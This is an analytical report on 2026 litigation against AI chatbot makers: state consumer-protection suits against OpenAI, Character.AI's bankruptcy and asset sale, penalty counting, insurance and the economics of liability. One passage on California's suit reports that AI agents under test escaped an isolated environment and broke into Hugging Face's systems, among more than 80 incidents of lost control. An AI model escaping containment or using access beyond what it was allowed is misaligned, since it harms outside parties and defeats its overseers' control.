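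Florida's case includes both vague and specific claims by OpenAI about safety. Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, which describes ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind". Florida replies, "Not so." But designers can think about safety and still make a dangerous product, so the phrase promises almost nothing. "Core to our mission" is nearly as vague. The promise of 20% of computing power is specific, but few people would have chosen a chatbot because of it, and a court may find that it did not mislead consumers to their detriment.

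The company's claim about teenagers gives the state its strongest argument. "Helps" weakens the claim, but "by default" describes how the product works before anyone changes a setting, which a court can check. The claim is also aimed at parents, the people most likely to rely on it, who have less reason to look for protections they believe are already on. "Team of Ph.D. level experts" falls in between. Nobody would take "in your pocket" literally, but many people might well believe that the answers are as good as an expert's, which researchers can test.

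Context can also make a vague assurance misleading. A reader might reasonably discount "built with safety in mind" on a billboard but take it more seriously on a page that tells parents how to protect a child. A company that knew of a serious danger when it wrote such a page might also be liable for not mentioning it, because Florida's Act covers omissions as well as statements.

### Published risks

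OpenAI can also defend itself by pointing out that it publishes a great deal about what can go wrong, including the GPT-4 report that Florida quotes and the 2024 warning about social relationships with GPT-4o. It is difficult to accuse the company of concealing risks that it has described publicly.

That defense works better for expert readers than for parents. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies mailed small checks with fine print on the back saying that anyone who cashed one agreed to pay for internet service. A federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive because of the overall impression it made, even though the fine print was accurate. Florida's courts give weight to federal decisions of this kind. Parents who see an advertisement are even less likely to read a technical report than the recipients were to read the back of the check. The notice inside ChatGPT is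 much easier to see, but "can make mistakes" suggests a wrong date or a bad sum, not that the chatbot might discuss suicide with a child for hours.

California's suit alleges that OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 4, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection laws and asked it to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16, alleging deception and a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

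OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reports help OpenAI only if they give a fair picture. A partial list can mislead people more than no list, because they may assume it is complete. But OpenAI might have found some of the incidents after it published the 27, or used a narrower definition in public, so the dates and definitions will matter more than the two totals.

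### What counts as one violation

Florida's Act allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation but does not define what counts as one violation. The state could count advertisements, users or conversations. The complaint gives only rough numbers of ChatGPT users ("millions" in Florida and "tens of thousands" under 13), so the quantities in this table are assumptions.

| Unit | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
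|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 50 | $500,000 |
| User under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| User of any age | 3 million | $30 billion |
| Conversation (100 per user) | 300 million | $3 trillion |

OpenAI could easily pay the smallest of these penalties, but the largest is more than three times the $850 billion that Florida gives as the company's value. The total depends much more on what counts as a violation than on the maximum penalty for each one. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that Idaho seeks $5,000 per violation, Iowa up to $40,000 and Nebraska $50,000 under its design law. Nebraska's figure is ten times Idaho's, but counting 3 million users as violations instead of 50 advertisements would multiply the total by 60,000.

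California's courts have had to decide before what counts as one violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's highest court counted one violation per customer, however many false claims that customer heard. In a later case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted about 275,000 violations and set a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court cut the total from $344 million to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not shown what sales representatives said to doctors in conversation.

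The same problem would make it hard for Florida to count each ChatGPT conversation as a separate breach. Most conversations are about recipes, homework or code, and the state would need evidence that each one it counted was deceptive or unfair. Counting every user is also doubtful for the deception claim, because many never saw the LinkedIn post. Counting by user best fits the claim about children's data, because each child whose data OpenAI knowingly collected without consent would be a separate breach. A judge can also set a penalty far below the maximum, and the Constitution's ban on excessive fines applies to the states.

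### Orders to change the product or stop building models

The states want much more than the usual remedy for a misleading claim, which is an order to stop making it. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would, while the case continues, keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as still under deliberation, and the court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December. Idaho and Iowa want outside experts to verify OpenAI's safeguards before the company tests more advanced models. Iowa also wants OpenAI to delete data it has collected from the state's residents.

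These requests go well beyond the evidence about advertising. If OpenAI misled parents, it could correct the claim or add the protections it had promised without stopping its research. Keeping every minor off ChatGPT would also limit what teenagers may read and ask about, which raises a First Amendment problem that a ban on false advertising does not. Florida waited almost four months after suing before it asked for urgent relief, but the Hugging Face break-in happened in the meantime, which helps it explain the timing. Nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November to halt frontier development, partly under California's law on unfair business practices, will have to justify an even broader order.

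### Meta's settlement with the states

The closest model for these suits is the states' case against Meta, in which attorneys general also alleged that the company had built its products to hold young people's attention, collected children's data without proper consent and misled the public about safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the August 2026 settlement at $18 billion, while Newsroom America says the states' consumer-protection strategy won $942 million from Meta.

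These figures may measure different things, since Meta has also lost money in individual states. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million under the state's consumer-protection law. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, that implies at least 75,000 violations. The difference between the figures matters to anyone using the Meta settlement to estimate what other cases might cost. Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, so $18 billion is roughly a month's revenue, while $942 million is less than two days' revenue.

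Some terms of Meta's settlement depend on what its rivals do, according to the title of an analysis that Bernard and Hendrix cite. A company that restricts teenagers' use on its own may lose them to a competitor with fewer restrictions. OpenAI made a similar point when it told the eight states that policies should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". This is a good argument for legislation, but it does not excuse a company's false statement about its own product. The settlement leaves courts without a ruling on which of the states' theories were right.

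### Kentucky and Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in January 2026, around the time the company settled with Megan Garcia and other families. Those settlements did not bind the state, which was not a party to them. Attorney General Russell Coleman alleged that the company had presented the app as harmless entertainment while its characters exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. An unredacted version of the complaint became public in October.

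Character Technologies has said that users' safety is its highest priority, and it had stopped offering open-ended chat to minors before Kentucky sued. That change weakens the case for an order about the company's future conduct, but the state can still seek penalties for earlier violations. Google still says, as it did in *Garcia*, that it did not make the app.

Character.AI's notices that its characters are not real people are a reasonable defense against a claim that the app passed software off as human. They are a weaker defense in Kentucky's case, because a parent can know that a character is fictional and still not expect it to encourage a child to self-harm. Arguing puffery, meaning sales exaggeration that no one would take literally, would not help the company much against Pennsylvania's claim about a character's medical license, because the state can look up a license.

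## The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, which Kentucky and Pennsylvania are suing, has nearly run out of money. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, nine months after it announced settlements with Megan Garcia and other families. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it rearranges its debts or looks for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would shut the app down if nobody made an acceptable offer.

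### From a billion-dollar valuation to Chapter 11

In March 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm a16z put $150 million into Character Technologies at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, notes that the company had no revenue at the time.

In August 2024 the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google under the $2.7 billion licensing deal, and dozens of colleagues left too. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) reports that the general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive and within days faced about 100 employees who wanted to know what would happen to the company. Press reports at the time said that Google's money bought out the startup's investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion.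 If so, most of it went to shareholders, and little was left to pay for computing or to compensate anyone the app had injured. Garcia sued two months after the deal, when the company had already lost its leading researchers.

Colin Adams, the current chief executive, described the company's finances in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the main figures from the news site 404 Media. The 2026 costs in this table are monthly averages calculated from eight-month totals.

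| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

To try to avoid bankruptcy, the company stopped developing its own large models, adapted freely available ones, and moved to cheaper chips, which halved its computing bill in two years. It also cut staff and introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. The computing bill still exceeded the best month's revenue.

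### How far the suits caused the failure

Computing and salaries together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026. Even if revenue had matched its best month all year, the company would have lost more than $4 million a month before legal fees.

The same figures put a rough limit on the legal bills. If the company was losing $8.5 million a month and spending $9.5 million on computing and salaries, its other spending was $1 million less than its revenue, or at most $4.3 million a month. That is at most about half the loss, and it includes rent, marketing and all other expenses as well as lawyers. The estimate assumes that August was a typical month, and it would not include a large one-time payment such as a settlement.

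*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed enormous legal costs in its filings but described a business that was unsustainable even without them. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt.

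The suits could have done more damage indirectly. Startups that lose money survive by raising more, as OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly done, and an investor considering Character.AI in 2025 would have seen several unresolved suits over dead or injured children. The suits also pressured the company to end open-ended chat for minors that November. Roughly a tenth of its US accounts (about 2.1 million of 21.6 million) had a declared age under 18, and the ban may have affected more because many children lie about their age. Teenagers may rarely have paid for subscriptions, but they would have seen the new advertisements. Many employees quit because they doubted that the company would last, though a monthly loss of that size would have worried them even without the suits.

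The lawsuits therefore probably hastened a failure that was already likely. The main doubt is whether a new investor would have rescued the company if nobody had sued, which court filings can't show. Google's deal suggests that the buyer that knew the business best wanted its researchers and technology and was willing to leave the app behind.

The bankruptcy filings should show how much Character.AI was spending on lawyers by the summer, because a bankrupt company has to list its debts, its recent lawsuits and its larger payments to creditors in the previous 90 days. They may not show what the January settlement cost. The parties had until about April to complete it, so any payment probably fell outside the 90 days, and Google or an insurer may have paid part of it.

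### The sale

Character Technologies has split its assets between two buyers. Disney, which sent the company a cease-and-desist letter over Disney characters in 2025, offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology. Disney also plans to hire most of the company's staff, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed one day before Character Technologies selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million for the app. The judge made Character Technologies reveal who was behind the bid, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

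Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated December 2. The bid is a little over 1% of what Google paid in 2024. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Neither sale is final. The judge was due to consider both on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

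The bids total about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company owes. The amount left for creditors could be much lower, because the company signed a prepayment agreement with Disney in September and may already have spent some of Disney's money.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia challenged the terms on November 23. They objected that the buyer would get users' private chats, including conversations with "therapist" characters, without having to follow the company's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The company now says that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer and that it is transferring the chats only so that people can keep using the app. That nominally meets one of the states' main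 demands. But the states argued in October that the company had probably misclassified many children as adults, and those children's chats would still go to the buyer.

### What a family could still collect

Suppose a family claims that a Character.AI chatbot injured their daughter in 2025, and that they had not settled by October 12. The bankruptcy filing immediately halted any suit against the company. This "automatic stay" keeps the first plaintiff who wins from taking everything and saves the company from fighting in many courts at once. The judge can lift it for a particular case, and judges often do when an insurer would pay the judgment.

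The family must then file a claim in the bankruptcy by a deadline. Lenders with rights over particular assets collect from those assets first. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' and bankers' fees, are paid next, followed by certain wages and taxes. The family ranks below all of these as an unsecured creditor, alongside landlords and suppliers but ahead of shareholders, who are paid last.

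Unsecured creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims. As an invented example, suppose $35 million remains and the company owes them $160 million, including $100 million for injuries. Each would receive about 22 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would get about $1.1 million. A family still owed money from the January settlement would be paid at the same rate.

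The value of an injury claim is uncertain until a court has tried it, and waiting for every trial would delay payment to everyone else. A bankruptcy judge can estimate uncertain claims to avoid this delay, but Congress restricted that power for injury and death claims. The judge may estimate such a claim to decide how much a family's vote on the company's repayment plan should count. Deciding how much the family receives requires a trial in a federal district court, with a jury if the family wants one.

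Few claimants in large bankruptcies get that far, because most plans set up a fund that pays according to a schedule. Claimants' choices under such a plan can be very hard to undo. In the Boy Scouts of America's bankruptcy, two people with sexual abuse claims chose a quick payment of $3,500 and later asked to withdraw that choice. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware refused in July 2026, partly because creditors cannot modify a plan after a court has confirmed it, according to Stretto's *Irrevocable by Design* (2026).

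The family probably can't sue the buyer instead. Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The appeals court for Delaware let American Airlines buy TWA's assets free of employees' discrimination claims in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003). It reasoned that a buyer who inherited those claims would pay less, which would favor the employees over higher-ranking creditors. The buyer would still be liable for injuries its own conduct caused after the sale.

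A family that never heard about the sale might still be able to sue the buyer. General Motors sold its business in bankruptcy in 2009 without telling owners of certain cars about a dangerous ignition switch. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York held that the buyer could not use the sale order to block those owners' claims, because the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not properly notified them. According to the Illinois attorney general's office, Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged. If it knew which users were in danger, their families could argue that a general notice on a blog was not enough. The New York decision does not bind a Delaware court, however.

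State enforcement is an exception to the stay. Kentucky can continue its suit, as can Pennsylvania's medical board, which filed the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Notice to Defend* (2026). A court could order changes to the app or set a penalty, but the states would have to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy. If the company liquidates, penalties generally rank behind compensation for people it harmed, so Kentucky would not take money from injured families. The states have a stronger interest in the app's future than in penalties. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they told the court in October that the ban on open-ended chat for minors was voluntary and a purchaser could reverse it.

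### Google and the founders

The stay normally protects only the bankrupt company. The January settlement with the families also included Google, Shazeer and De Freitas, but it does not stop anyone else from suing them. Kentucky's *Complaint* names both founders as defendants, but not Google.

Even with a rich co-defendant, the family might not collect everything a jury awards. In a state with a rule like California's, each defendant pays only its own share of losses such as companionship. Suppose a jury values that loss at $10 million and assigns 70% of the fault to Character Technologies and 30% to Google. Google would pay $3 million. At 22 cents on the dollar, the bankrupt company would pay about $1.5 million of its $7 million, and the family would lose the other $5.5 million. California makes an exception for companies that supplied the same defective product, each of which can owe the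 full amount. The family could therefore recover more than Google's 30% share from Google if it proves that Google made a component of the app.

Google and the founders might offer money to the bankruptcy in return for an order ending every suit against them. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that bankruptcy law does not let a judge end claims against someone who is not bankrupt without the claimants' consent. In that case, members of the Sackler family, who owned the maker of the opioid OxyContin, had taken about $11 billion out of the company and offered up to $6 billion in return for protection from lawsuits.

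Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the victims would lose the money they had been promised. They did not lose it, because in November 2025 a judge approved a new Purdue plan worth about $7.4 billion that let creditors choose whether to release the Sacklers. But the Court did not define consent, and judges disagree about whether people agree to a release by failing to return a form. A family that doesn't return the form could therefore still lose a claim against Google.

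The ruling doesn't protect claims that belong to the company, so the company can settle or sell them with the judge's approval. These might include a claim to recover money that went to shareholders in 2024, if the Google deal left the company unable to pay its debts, but no court has tested such a claim. Bankruptcy law covers such payments only if they were made within two years before the filing. The deal missed that limit by about two months, but state laws generally allow four years. Disney's $20 million also buys "certain Company claims", which the company did not identify in its announcement.

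### The judgment-proof problem

Liability is supposed to make companies careful before anyone gets hurt. It works less well on a company that could not pay for the harm, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company has assets *A* and a chance *p* of causing harm *H*, it expects to pay

*p* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

If a company worth $50 million has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. But the company can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay $5 million. It would therefore expect to lose money by spending $20 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would save society far more than it cost.

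The kind of liability also matters. Suppose a different safeguard costs $4 million and cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $2.5 million in expected payments, so the company would not buy it. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts regard this safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would save the company all $5 million of its expected payments, so the company would buy it. For a company with few assets, negligence may therefore produce more care than strict liability, even though it is easier on defendants.

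Character Technologies fits the example fairly well now. If it had no other debts, the $45 million in cash from its two sales would cover about seven verdicts the size of the $6 million award in the first Los Angeles social-media trial. A startup losing $8.5 million a month would also spend $50 million in about six months, long before most juries reached a verdict. The example fits 2023 less well, because the founders and investors then had a company worth $1 billion to protect. The formula also omits their concern for their reputations and the possibility that the founders could be sued personally.

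One remedy is compulsory insurance. A fair premium for the risk in the example would be $100 million, which the company could not afford, so it would have to make the product much safer or not release it. Insurers, however, have few verdicts from which to estimate the risk.

Another remedy is to hold a startup's wealthier partners liable. According to Garcia, Google declined to release LaMDA because of safety concerns, then later supplied computing power to the startup founded by LaMDA's developers. If Google can benefit from the startup's product without sharing the liability, it has a reason to leave risky products to companies that can't pay for the harm.

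## What the suits could cost OpenAI and other large developers

Character Technologies could have afforded only a few large verdicts, while OpenAI could afford many. OpenAI has published very little about what it expects the suits to cost.

### What the companies have told investors

In March 2026, CNBC described a document that OpenAI had given prospective investors during a financing round. It listed at least 14 suits that ChatGPT users or their families had filed in California, blaming OpenAI's products for "mental illness leading to suicide, death or other injury". OpenAI said it was reviewing the cases in light of its safeguards and "the complex nature of the causes of mental illness". That complexity is also the core of its defense against the Raines. OpenAI called the document a standard legal disclosure and said it had used similar language for years, according to MIT Sloan Management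 Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. The general warnings may have been years old, but the list of suits was fairly new, since the Raines filed the first wrongful-death case only in August 2025.

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1. OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had submitted one confidentially (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). SEC rules require it to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). It appears not to have published the filing by early December.

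Even a public prospectus might contain no figure for the suits. Under US accounting rules, a company must set money aside for a lawsuit once a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company must disclose the risk and, where it can, a range of possible losses. No ChatGPT injury case appears to have reached a verdict, so OpenAI could plausibly say it has no basis for an estimate. It also has a reason to avoid giving one, because the families' lawyers would learn from a published reserve what the company was prepared to pay.

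Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft have warned in general terms in recent annual reports that AI could expose them to legal liability. The rules require little more of companies this large. A listed company normally has to describe a suit for damages only if the claim, together with similar ones, exceeds 10% of its current assets (cash and anything it expects to turn into cash within a year). Microsoft had about $191 billion in current assets in June 2025, so its threshold was around $19 billion. If its annual report doesn't mention the chatbot suits, investors can't infer that the claims are weak.

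Anthropic, which makes Claude, is not among the main defendants in the injury suits, but it has published more about its risks. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risk warnings in the filing. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic also discloses a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission and promises to cover some losses with no upper limit.

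Risk warnings in a prospectus are hard to weigh, because shareholders can sue over omitted risks and lawyers therefore include almost everything. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is firmer evidence of what a developer may have to pay. It came to about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, which shows how quickly small claims add up. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, so it could easily afford the payment.

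### Costs other than compensation

Any punitive damages would be added to compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, which still leaves a wide range. The $3 million punitive award in the first Los Angeles social-media trial would have been $27 million at nine times the compensation. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so OpenAI would have to pay them itself.

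Most cases will probably settle, and the price will depend on both the average of the possible verdicts and how widely they vary. Suppose OpenAI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a case and a 20% chance of losing $50 million. Its expected loss is $10 million, but it might pay more than that to avoid a verdict that would encourage other people to sue. Writing for the law firm BakerHostetler, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton warn in *USA Trends and Developments* (2026) that this kind of volatility can push companies to settle even when they are unlikely to be liable. They add that even a company that wins may have its reputation damaged first.

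State penalties could exceed all private awards combined if courts count violations broadly. State settlements can also require product changes, as Meta's did, according to The Information.

A design change costs money every year. If a court required OpenAI to make ChatGPT end some conversations or exclude some users, and this reduced the company's revenue by 2%, OpenAI would lose about $260 million a year at the 2025 level. After two years, the loss would exceed the total of fifty $10 million awards. The 2% is an assumption, and a safer product might also gain customers, particularly schools and hospitals.

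The suits do not seem to have delayed OpenAI's fundraising. It announced $110 billion of funding in February 2026, and CNBC reported the next month that it was close to raising another $10 billion from the investors who had seen the list of suits. Its planned share sale has been delayed, but reportedly for other reasons. Business Today (2026) wrote in June that Sam Altman refused to accept a valuation below $1 trillion, and Sacra, a research firm, reports that in September he ruled out a 2026 listing because of concerns about AI safety.

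Investors could still react strongly to a verdict. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* values OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 1% fall would cost its shareholders $8.5 billion. OpenAI itself would lose much less, because it would only have to sell a slightly larger stake to raise the same amount.

### Fifty claimants or five thousand

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion. The claimant numbers and average payments in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the total changes with each. The totals leave out legal fees, penalties and the cost of design changes.

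| Assumed claimants | Assumed average payment | Total | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10 million | $500 million | 4% |
| 50 | $30 million | $1.5 billion | 11% |
| 5,000 | $1 million | $5 billion | 38% |
| 50,000 | $100,000 | $5 billion | 38% |

Tripling a $10 million payment to each of fifty families would add $1 billion to the total cost. Raising the number of claimants from fifty to five thousand would add $4.5 billion, even if each received only $1 million. The number of claimants matters most because it is so uncertain. It could be anywhere from dozens to tens of thousands, while the average payment might vary by a factor of ten or a hundred.

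Roughly 1.2 million users a week have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them have no claim, but if one in 240 sued, there would be five thousand claims.

Filing deadlines and the expense of proving causation will limit the number of suits. California generally gives people two years to sue over an injury or a death, so many claims about GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026, will expire by early 2028. For children who survived their injuries, the two years usually start when they turn 18. Because proving causation is expensive in each case, lawyers who earn a share of the winnings will turn down people whose chat logs are ambiguous. If OpenAI began to settle in bulk, however, lawyers could file weaker claims and wait for an offer.

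Revenue is an imperfect measure of what OpenAI can afford. The company lost $38.5 billion in 2025, according to figures from the writer Ed Zitron cited by Fortune, so a $5 billion bill would have increased that loss by about 13%. OpenAI also told investors it had committed to spend roughly $665 billion on computing through 2030, and $5 billion is less than 1% of that. The company could pay for the worst outcome in the table as long as investors keep financing spending on that scale. If they stopped, it would struggle to pay for computing well before payments to the families became a problem.

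### What Roundup and opioids cost

A few trials can set the price of many other claims, as happened with Roundup, a weedkiller that plaintiffs blame for a cancer called non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Bayer acquired Roundup when it bought Monsanto in 2018, and it lost the first three trials, all in California. Juries awarded a total of about $2.4 billion, which judges later cut to around $130 million. In June 2020 Bayer agreed to pay between $8.8 billion and $9.6 billion to deal with about 125,000 existing claims, without admitting that Roundup causes cancer.

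That comes to roughly $70,000 to $77,000 per claim, far below the $1 million per claim that the table assumes for five thousand claims. At $77,000 each, five thousand claims against OpenAI would cost $385 million, or 3% of its 2025 revenue. The Roundup average is probably too low for the death of a healthy teenager and too high for someone who recovered from a delusion after a few weeks.

The chatbot cases differ from the Roundup cases in ways that could make them cheaper or more expensive. The Roundup plaintiffs had one kind of disease, and in 2015 an agency of the World Health Organization had classified the weedkiller's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic. US regulators disagreed, but lawyers could still recruit clients by diagnosis and build every case on the same science. Chatbot plaintiffs have no such finding, and their injuries range from debt to death. But OpenAI may hold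 a transcript of every conversation that a plaintiff blames, while Bayer had no record of what Roundup did inside a customer's body.

Cancer can take many years to appear, so Bayer kept facing claims over old exposure. In February 2026 Monsanto proposed to pay up to $7.25 billion more, over as long as 21 years. The chatbot injuries in the current suits mostly followed months of use, so if OpenAI fixed a dangerous design, new claims about it should stop fairly soon.

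The opioid cases are closer to the suits by state attorneys general. In 2021, three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson offered states and local governments up to $26 billion, mainly to pay for treating and preventing addiction. The distributors could spread their $21 billion over 18 years. If OpenAI owed $5 billion on similar terms, it would pay about $280 million a year, or 2% of its 2025 revenue. Governments could demand so much from the opioid companies because they had paid for years of emergency care, policing and treatment. No state has yet documented public costs from chatbots near that scale.

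### Insurance

Ordinary business liability insurance pays for accidental injuries to other people and usually for the legal defense. Many American insurers write these policies on standard forms from the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, Verisk has offered clauses that insurers can add to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, while a narrower one leaves bodily injury covered. Each insurer decides whether to use them, so two companies with similar chatbots may have very different protection.

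The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time.

Insurers have few past verdicts to go on, and they find it hard to predict what a language model will write. Their biggest worry is that many claims could arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, it will pay for about ten of them a year, or $100 million, and the total will rarely exceed $200 million. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

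The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. No later figure appears to be public. The full amount would pay for 60% of the fifty-claimant total in the table's first row but only 6% of the $5 billion total, and OpenAI might need some of it for copyright claims. An insurer could also refuse to pay by arguing that the injuries were not accidents. Meta's insurers have argued this in the social-media litigation, where plaintiffs allege that the company deliberately designed its platforms to hold children's attention. The allegations that help families win punitive damages could therefore make it harder for OpenAI to collect on its insurance.

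The same newspaper reported that OpenAI had discussed self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for claims. A company can do this by creating a "captive", an insurance company that it owns. A captive makes its owner save in advance, but the owner still bears the whole risk unless the captive buys cover from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

Anthropic reports a similar gap. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophe. That warning is about disasters far larger than the current injury suits. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million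 or $500 million at one company. Fifty awards of $10 million would total $500 million, so insurers could probably cover them if they chose to.

If insurers withdraw, families suing OpenAI lose little because the company can pay them anyway, but families suing a startup would lose much more. An insurer that expects to pay for injuries also has a reason to demand tests and safeguards before it sells a policy. Excluding those injuries from coverage removes that pressure from the smaller companies that may need it most.

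### The case for liability and the case against it

Without liability, OpenAI alone would pay to build a safeguard and lose usage because of it, while the benefit would go mostly to users who might never know they had needed it. Having to pay for injuries it could have prevented gives OpenAI a reason to add the safeguard.

The opposing argument is that developers also earn only a small part of the value they create. Suppose letting ChatGPT discuss medication is worth $50 million a year to users, earns OpenAI $5 million because most of them pay nothing, and causes $10 million of harm that no reasonable safeguard could prevent. Society gains $40 million, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 million and remove the feature, which would most hurt people who can't easily see a doctor.

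This is a good argument against making developers pay for every injury, but the law doesn't generally do that. Under negligence, a careful company would owe nothing for the $10 million, and under *Barker*'s risk-benefit test it could cite the $50 million in its defense. The argument is stronger against the consumer-expectations test, which doesn't weigh benefits, and against juries, which see the patient who died but not the people the feature helped.

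Liability may also protect large companies from competition. Suppose defending a group of injury suits costs $20 million a year. That is about 0.15% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue but nearly a third of what Character.AI would have earned in a year if every month had matched its best. A small developer might avoid making chatbots for companionship or health, or sell itself to a larger company that can better afford the legal defense. But the small developer may also have weaker safeguards, and exempting it from liability would leave its users with no remedy.

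### Evidence on liability and innovation

Economists have mostly studied these effects in manufacturing and medicine. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturers with different expected liability costs. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more spending on product research, about 15% more at the average liability cost. At very high levels, the relationship reversed. They argue that moderate liability gives companies a reason to design safer products, while extreme liability makes abandoning the product more attractive.

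In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American states that had limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, for instance by capping damages. Patents for medical devices fell by about 14% on average, with the largest drops in the fields where patients sue most often. Doctors who face fewer suits seem to have less reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes, which gives inventors less reason to develop it.

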